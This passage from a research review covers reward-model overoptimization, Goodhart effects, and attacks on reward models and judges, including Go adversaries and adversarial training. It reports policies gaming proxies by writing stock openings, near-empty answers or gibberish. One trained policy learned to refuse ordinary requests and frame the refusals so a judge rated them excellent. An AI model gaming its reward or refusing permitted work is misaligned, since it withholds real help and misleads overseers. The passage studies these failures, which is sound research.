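An *adversarial* effect requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the cobra case as adversarial because the breeders wanted the bounty, while the government wanted fewer snakes.

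Gao and colleagues applied these categories to reward models. If the true value and the noise are independent and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, this much true value:

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true value, the result is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The true value rises by less than the proxy score, but it keeps rising as long as the proxy score does, so a purely regressional effect of this kind can't make the policy worse.

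In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the true objective, represented by a gold reward model, eventually fell. They attribute this mainly to extremal effects. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to prefer longer answers without limit, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. With a long enough tail, optimization can do harm even if the policy produces only familiar outputs. The rare-flaw example is a borderline case, because the starting model already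 gives the flawed answer, but very rarely.

Ordinary reward-model training is mostly regressional and extremal, and it is not adversarial under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. The 2021 agenda uses "adversarial" for any strong search that finds a proxy's errors. A case can therefore meet one definition without meeting the other. No learned model made a mistake in the cobra bounty, but it was adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. A policy that drifts into repeating overrated tokens is adversarial in the agenda's sense even if it has no goals.

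The taxonomy's boundary isn't perfectly sharp either. Manheim and Garrabrant also count as adversarial those cases where an incentive changes an agent's goals and the agent's own optimization then causes extremal effects. If a trained policy is regarded as an agent, most of reinforcement learning could fall in this category. The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It also points out that this category is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal ones are defined in terms of statistics, though its author has more or less come to accept this mismatch.

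Gao and colleagues use the term adversarial Goodhart for cases where the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They judged their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models became capable of it. A policy that could work out where its reward model is wrong would not have to find the flaw by chance, so the flaw's rarity, which protects best-of-100 in the example above, would offer much less protection.

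## What happens when a reward model is optimized too hard?

As a policy optimizes a reward model, its answers usually get better for a while and then get worse, even though the reward model's score keeps going up. This is called *overoptimization*. Researchers had often seen it before 2022, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Much of the later work uses some version of their experiment.

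### A reward model in place of people

Finding the point where answers start getting worse requires judging them at many stages of optimization. The differences between stages are small, so each stage needs many judgments, and paying people for all of them would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a *gold reward model*, a fixed network with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from OpenAI's earlier work on human feedback. In the experiment, an answer counts as better if the gold model gives it a higher score.

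The researchers used a policy to generate pairs of answers to the same prompts, scored the answers with the gold model, and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on the optimization. They scaled gold reward so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

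One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n sampling picked these answers:

| Answers drawn | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

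The proxy scores the tornado much higher than the sponge. The gold model isn't perfect either, since it scores the pothole slightly higher than the sponge. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that two simple formulas fit the results:

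Best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly further optimization stops raising it.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. This is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1).

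For an invented proxy with a = 1 and b = 0.2, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 2.5², or 6.25 nats (the unit for KL divergence measured with natural logarithms). If best-of-n's KL divergence equals the bound given earlier, log n − 1 + 1/n, which is how Gao and colleagues computed it, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. Gold reward then declines slowly. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 samples and doesn't fall to zero until about 200 billion.

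Reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to b, because b appears inside an exponential. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at about 20 nats and has a height of 1.8. If b is 0.3 instead, the peak moves to about 106 nats and its height to 3.1. (The two formulas use b differently, so a value from one means little in the other.)

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less trustworthy because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, which can't be right. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse.

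### What moved the peak in 2022

With the data and policy held fixed, a and b changed smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, the same a worked for every size, and only b fell. Larger proxies therefore gave higher peaks, and the trend was regular enough to predict them.

More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no gain, while training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

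Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, but size seemed to have little effect on overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. If larger policies were better at finding flaws in the proxy, the larger one should have peaked earlier.

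The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they ran all their other experiments without a penalty.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A divergence of 10 nats can therefore mean heavy optimization under one method and light optimization under the other. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy score rather than KL divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

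### Why simple noise can't explain the fall

Regressional errors alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. If true value and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, gold reward keeps rising with the proxy score, however strong the noise is.

Extreme errors may be more common than a bell curve allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective if their distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline.

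A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence by exploiting enormous errors very rarely. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The starting model then gives an answer overrated by 1,000 points or more once in a billion tries. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it uses errors of a million points instead, it needs them only once in 100,000 answers to gain the same 10 points, and the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The KL penalty is then tiny, and there is no real improvement because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

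If errors were light-tailed, with the chance of an error larger than t equal to e^(−t), the same gain would require about 10 nats no matter how large the errors were. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises true value without limit when errors and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

The heavy-tail theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training may not find them. A cap on the reward would also rule them out. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for text with a very high score, but the text they found was too improbable to be worth exploiting. A policy that used their best find 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the starting model and raised its average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might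 do better, and OpenAI's reward models may have been different, but heavy tails probably don't explain the bend in the 2022 curves.

Kwa and colleagues instead suggest that the errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within one standard deviation of the average. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy isn't biased.

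In this example, answers with a proxy score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74. When the threshold is raised to 4, the average drops to about 0.32, because truly excellent answers are so rare that mediocre ones with lucky scores outnumber them. The average true value therefore rises and then falls as the threshold increases, even without bias, heavy tails or strange inputs.

The effect of optimization also depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small exact example in which the proxy overrates some bad outputs that are rare at first. As optimization increases, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40. If the largest error is the same size but is on an output that is already common, true reward can end up at 0.04, even with a method that can change the model only in limited ways.

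### What this says about robustness

Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to extremal effects, so they interpret its steady drop in larger reward models as improved robustness. This is probably the best early evidence for the diagnosis in the 2021 agenda. The proxies learned from the gold model's choices, so when gold reward fell, it fell because the proxies made errors in reproducing those choices.

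But the experiment could hardly have come out any other way on this point, because the gold model both supplied the labels and defined what was good. That left no misspecified intent for the policy to exploit, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. The results show that a reward model's errors are enough to cause overoptimization, but not what share of proxy gaming in real systems comes from such errors.

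The experiment supports the remedy only indirectly, because nobody attacked a proxy and retrained it on the successful attacks. The gains came from making the proxy larger and training it on more data. If the proxy's errors are like those in Kwa and colleagues' example, improving its accuracy on ordinary mediocre answers would help most, and searching for bizarre inputs might miss the problem.

### The same curve without a reward model

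Some newer methods never train a separate reward model. The best known, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), trains the policy directly on the human comparisons. It makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the starting model, and the rejected answer less likely. In effect, the policy serves as its own proxy, with a reward of β·log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give an answer.

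Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization still occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, even though there is no fixed scorer for the policy to exploit. With each method, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, trying seven values of β, which controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. In place of the gold reward model, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

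The win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When β allowed large changes, the best results often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit these curves well, but a plain quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula for it.

Larger models were less prone to overoptimization, and the largest one trained with IPO showed little or none. In DPO a larger policy is also a larger proxy, so this finding is consistent with the result on reward-model size and need not contradict the 2022 result on policy size.

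Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data that leaves very different policies equally good under the training objective. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contains only two comparisons, one in which a person preferred the first answer to the second and one in which another person preferred the second to the first. A policy that gives each of these two answers half the time fully optimizes DPO's training objective, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real data covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, which leaves enormous room for such policies. In a small simulation, the trained policies did shift probability onto sequences outside the data.

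The robustness remedy is more complicated with DPO because there is no separate scorer to attack and retrain. Any hardening has to happen in the policy's own training, for instance by collecting comparisons of the answers the policy has started to give.

### Newer models and language-model judges

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3-era models. Many developers now use *judges* as reward models. These are language models that read an answer and write out a score or verdict, and some reason at length first.

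Papers from 2026 still find that the gold score rises and then falls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Policies trained against judges that didn't reason before scoring mostly ended up with the highest possible score from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from *rubrics*, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. In one medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

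Later experiments have also found a benefit from larger reward models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but none prevented the fall. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing policies with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that answered directly, increasing size continued to help even when the judge was more than three times the size of the policy. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

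Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fit was excellent, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit almost as well.

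Both formulas imply sharply diminishing returns. If the achievable gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how far to optimize, which is that the KL divergence should grow roughly as log M. They tested the data formula with best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning, but not with actual policy training.

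More training data looks more helpful by another measure, the share of the rise in proxy score that the gold reward does not match. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), this share under best-of-64 sampling was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Extra data may therefore improve the accuracy of the proxy score more than the quality of the best answers.

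The evidence on KL penalties is mixed, but mostly compatible with the 2022 result. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments with a penalty, gold reward plateaued, as one would expect if the penalty works like early stopping. Proxy scores kept rising, and by the end 41% to 66% of their total gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. However, Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and gold scores collapsed under all of them.

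A penalty can also stop a policy too soon. In Raychev and colleagues' tests, gold ratings were highest with the weakest penalty. Those runs were short and, by rough estimates, moved the policies less than one nat, so they probably ended well before a penalty would have been useful.

The finding on policy size is now in some doubt. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies with reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. Larger policies may therefore find a judge's weaknesses sooner after all. But Raychev and colleagues measured the peaks in training steps, while Gao and colleagues compared them by KL divergence. Larger policies also did better with judges that answered directly.

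Gao and colleagues also had weak evidence in 2022 that two reward models with the same error on test data would withstand optimization equally well, but Raychev and colleagues' experiments count against this. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set, yet the direct judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. One partly trained reasoning judge, with an accuracy of 79.2%, also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. As in the rare-flaw example, a judge's accuracy on a fixed sample is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers a policy will eventually find.

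Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning, finding that only policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge. Their gold judge reasons before it answers, while Raychev and colleagues' gold judge doesn't. In both studies, the better-performing judges were of the same type as the gold judge, so the results may partly measure resemblance to the gold judge. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare a sample of the outputs, it chose those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

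When Liu and colleagues read the answers of their most successful policy, a model with only 8 billion parameters, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to present the refusals in a way that the gold judge wrongly rated as excellent. A different judge, GPT-4.1, also overrated its answers, and on a public creative-writing benchmark the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. On a chart of gold reward, this run looks like a complete success, with no peak and no decline.

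## How easily can reward models be fooled?

In the overoptimization experiments, researchers trained a policy and waited for its gold score to fall. Researchers can also look for a reward model's errors directly, by altering an answer or searching for a bad one that scores well. Nearly every model they have attacked this way has been easy to fool. It is less clear how much this matters for training, because an attacker can try inputs that a policy would never write.

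### Rewording, searching and training

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested three *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Two were versions of Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third was a Qwen model with 7 billion. Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its estimate at the last step is the overall score. Qwen checks each step for mistakes, so the overall score is that of the worst step.

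The mildest test only edited existing solutions. Rephrasing a step or making it wordier mostly changed the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it should. Edits that broke the reasoning had less consistent effects. When the researchers inserted a false assumption, Qwen's score fell by 0.78 on average, but that of the larger Skywork model fell by only 0.15. (When they paired solutions with unrelated questions, the paper's charts and its table of averages disagree about which model did better.)

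The researchers next ran a gradient search, which uses a network's internal calculations to work out which changes would raise its score. They looked for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when added to them. With the small Skywork model, the tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and they also raised the scores of flawed solutions to eight other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model was much harder to fool, and its scores on the other problems rose from 0.32 to 0.39 at best. The search failed with Qwen, where even the best tokens it found lowered the score.

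Finally, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on competition mathematics problems, with the reward model's score as its only reward. With the small Skywork model, the score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never went above about 4%. With Qwen as the reward model, which the gradient search couldn't fool, the policy was getting a perfect score and no correct answers within 100 steps. It had learned to answer with a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mistakes for the reward model to penalize.

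This reversal is probably the paper's most useful result. The gradient search could only add tokens to a flawed solution, so the flawed step still lowered Qwen's score, whereas the policy could leave out the solution altogether. A reward model's resistance to one kind of search may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

To measure how much of the policy's gain with Skywork came from style, the researchers also rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can hardly have come from better mathematics, because so few answers were correct.

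Rewording ordinary solutions barely changed their scores, but rewording the trained policy's solutions changed their scores a lot. During training, the policy had evidently learned particular phrasings that the reward model overrates, which the test on ordinary solutions barely revealed.

The experiment was a hard test for any reward model, though. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems, so training had very few correct solutions to reinforce. For a stronger policy, doing the mathematics might have been an easier way to raise its score.

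### Format, near-empty answers and nonsense

Other reward models fail on much simpler changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took ten of the best models on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. They changed the test's inputs in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. Accuracy dropped for models of all types and sizes, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing.

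One of these changes exposed a flaw in the test. In its mathematics problems, correct solutions always gave the final answer in one format and wrong solutions in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so the models had been relying partly on the format. A policy can switch formats immediately, without producing any unusual text.

Language-model judges can be fooled even when they only have to check an answer against a known correct one. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that do this and reply yes or no. They found the problem by accident when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only the opening words of a solution, but the judge kept accepting them as correct.

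Zhao and colleagues then gave ten near-empty answers of this kind, some of them just a punctuation mark, to a range of judges. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. The rates were much higher in some cases. GPT-4o, for example, accepted one of these answers to 54% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

Accuracy on normal answers did not reveal this vulnerability. On a sample of 500, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did.

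Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked a reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn high scores from it, but scrambled the tokens of each answer in a fixed way before the reward model saw them. The resulting answers were jumbles of code fragments and words from several languages. They averaged 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and all 800 scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

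Sequences of randomly chosen tokens scored −3.4 on average, and none beat GPT-5, so the reward model handles most nonsense correctly. The attack's high scores also depended on length. Shortening the answers in one version of the attack from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered their average score from above 30 to about 7.

### Which flaws does training reach?

As the argument in three inequalities implies, a flaw that training can't reach does no harm, however spectacular it is.

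*Exposure* is a simple way to think about this. Suppose each training step uses N answers, the policy produces a certain kind of bad answer with probability p, and the judge accepts it with probability a. Then the expected number of rewarded bad answers per step is

N × p × a

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this quantity to decide which flaws are worth testing in training. If a policy gives a bad answer about 4% of the time and the judge accepts it about 10% of the time, one answer in 250 is wrongly rewarded. With roughly 250 answers per step, training can reinforce the flaw about once a step. For one judge, exposure to two kinds of bad answer stayed below 0.17, or less than once every six steps, and the researchers didn't train against that judge.

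By this measure, the most exposed flaws are biases toward length, tone and confident phrasing. Some answers in every batch are longer or more confident than others, so training can reinforce those qualities from the first step if the reward model overrates them. Stock openings are also easy to reach, because many solutions begin with one and the policy only has to stop writing early. That probably explains why the policies in both Tiwari and colleagues' and Zhao and colleagues' experiments ended up answering with stock openings alone.

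The nonsense that Zhang and colleagues found is at the other extreme. Suppose a fluent starting model would give each token of a 2,000-token nonsense answer a one-in-a-thousand chance. A policy that always gave that answer would have a KL divergence of about 13,800 nats from the starting model. Even a weak KL penalty of β = 0.01 would subtract 138 points, while the nonsense scores only about 26 points higher than a GPT-5 answer.

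Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the scrambling gave their policy a head start. Before training, about 1% of the scrambled answers already beat GPT-5's, so a step of 512 answers gave training five or six successes to build on. An ordinary policy would not have this advantage, because its fluent answers reach the reward model unscrambled. The attack shows that the reward model's worst-case error is enormous, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary training would do.

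Still, a policy that is unlikely to find a flaw at the start of training may find it later, because each training step changes what the policy is likely to write next. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports one run in which a policy trained against an ordinary judge was writing gibberish by step 167 and empty answers from step 169, and the judge accepted both. So training can sometimes lead a policy to nonsense, at least when the judge is weak enough to reward the intermediate outputs.

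### A superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player

The reward models in these studies also make mistakes on ordinary answers, so they might be vulnerable to attack simply because their ability is limited. The board game Go is a good test of this explanation, since the best Go programs are far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by reinforcement learning in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, much as RLHF trains a policy against a fixed reward model. In the games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but when looking ahead it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

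The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version that played without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary.

The second adversary was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of lookahead per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Like a reward model, part of KataGo's network produces a score, which is its estimate of the chance of winning from a given position. In the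 games KataGo lost, this estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapsed just one move before the capture.

More lookahead helps, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it used 10 million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The adversary is a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

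KataGo trained against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor without fixing this weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find and remove the flaws that are easy to discover. They started their adversary from a random network, partly so that it would explore KataGo's weaknesses and not just become a stronger player. A search with a different starting point can therefore readily find a flaw that ordinary training misses. Once someone has found such a flaw, others can use it without repeating the search.

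### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo that used little lookahead beat the original adversary in all 50 of their games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that version, and the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 steps of lookahead.

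Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, they trained an adversary, then trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

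| Defense | Lookahead steps per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

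Rows for the same defense don't always involve the same opponent, and Tseng and colleagues report higher win rates in some other tests, including 90% after the nine rounds. The 91% result came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Most of the other adversaries still used the ring, but changed its size or the stones inside it in ways that human players handle easily. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular rings but not against rings in general.

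After each of the nine rounds of defense, KataGo could usually beat every adversary it had already met, and new attacks became harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds was trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but it won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 steps of lookahead. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The bottleneck was finding those attacks, since training the adversaries over the nine rounds took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

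Reward models face the harder version of this problem because the policy adapts to the reward model during each training run. Resistance to earlier attacks may therefore be weak evidence that a reward model will resist new ones.

### Do larger or more capable models resist better?

In the overoptimization experiments, larger reward models usually allowed more real improvement before the decline. Size helps less reliably against direct attacks.

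*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters on six classification tasks. The attacks searched for a short string of tokens that would change the model's answer when added to the text. On movie reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another about a fiftieth of its size.

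Two of the tasks used human preference comparisons, the same kind of data used to train reward models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models resisted attacks somewhat better when judging which answer was less harmful, but not clearly better when judging which was more helpful. Even without an attack, these models matched the human choice only about 70% of the time.

Random differences between training runs could also matter more than a doubling of model size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase, according to *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI's account of earlier results from the same project.

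Zhao and colleagues found that, among judges that check answers against a reference, the largest models could be easier to fool than smaller ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted near-empty answers 13% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter judge 67%. The smallest judge accepted the fewest, but it also barely agreed with human graders on normal answers.

Asking the judges to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts didn't reliably help. It lowered the large judge's error rate from 67% to 51% but raised the smaller one's from 13% to 40%. One possible explanation is that a judge that can solve the problem sometimes mistakes its own solution for the policy's. When Zhao and colleagues hid the question and showed the large judge only the two answers, its error rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero, which is consistent with this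 explanation.

Training a judge to reason may work better than just asking it to, but it isn't a full solution either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with their smallest judges (1.7 billion parameters), the policy trained against a reasoning judge reached a higher gold score than the one trained against a non-reasoning judge. Its gold score still fell afterwards, but by less.

Newer commercial models don't always resist attacks better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attacks meant to draw out harmful answers succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against the later Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under adaptive attacks came from refusing to engage with more prompts.

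Size has a clearer benefit once developers train a model on attacks. On several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that they used more overall.

The attacker kept an advantage at every model size that Howe and colleagues studied. If the defender doubled the compute it used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own compute. But the advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. Larger models also coped better when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the prompt to slightly earlier. Adversarial training did not reliably protect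 models of any size when the text came at the very beginning.

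## Can reward models be hardened, and does hardening stop the gaming?

Since the 2021 agenda, researchers have tried several ways to make reward models harder to exploit. These methods often delay gaming or limit the damage, but none has fully stopped it. Their benefit is also hard to measure, because most experiments use another model as the judge, and a policy can raise its scores from that judge without improving.

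### The case for hope from images

The most encouraging evidence comes from image classifiers. Suppose someone repeatedly adjusts a picture's pixels to raise a classifier's score for "dog". With an ordinary classifier, the resulting changes are imperceptible and meaningless, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). The same procedure adds features that people recognize as a dog's if the classifier was adversarially trained.

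Santurkar et al. (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to build a set of image tools. They trained a classifier adversarially, then changed pictures to raise its scores. That was enough to generate new images, fill in missing parts, increase resolution and turn one kind of object into another, although they had trained the classifier only to label pictures.

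Here an optimizer pushes a learned score as high as it can and produces what the score is meant to measure, which is what the agenda hopes for from a reward model. The robustness also seems to extend beyond the training, since adversarial training usually covers small changes to a picture and drawing a new object takes large ones. People can check the result by looking at it.

Looking like a dog is a much easier standard to meet than being a good answer, though. A picture with convincing fur might still show an animal with five legs. People notice that at once, but they could easily miss an equally serious mistake in a long legal argument.

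Making vision models robust has also reduced their accuracy, a concern raised in the agenda itself. *MAGIC* (2022), an image-synthesis method, compromises by using a "quasi-robust" classifier. This classifier is trained to resist only very small changes, so it keeps its high accuracy and is still useful for making images. A large loss of accuracy would be a serious problem for a reward model, because training depends on its ranking ordinary answers correctly. So far, experiments with reward models have found little or no loss.

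### Adversarial training of reward models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on damaged copies of the answers in their data. They misspelled or swapped words, replaced tokens with ones that gradient calculations picked to raise the score, or inserted an unrelated sentence. A damaged copy shouldn't score higher than the original, so they added a penalty for cases where it did:

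w · max(0, r(damaged answer) − r(original answer))²

The weight w sets how much the penalty matters. The researchers also borrowed a method from computer vision. They slightly shifted the numbers that represent each token inside the network, in the direction that most increased the network's error, and trained the network on the result. None of this needed new human labels, because damaging an answer in these ways rarely improves it.

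Researchers tested a hardened reward model with 3 billion parameters on 100 prompts by searching for edits that made a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. Each search could run for up to 512 steps and try 256 edits per step. For attacks that inserted a sentence, they counted an attack as successful if the sentence raised the preferred answer's score.

| Attack | Success before hardening | Success after hardening | Average steps before | Average steps after |
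|---|---|---|---|---|
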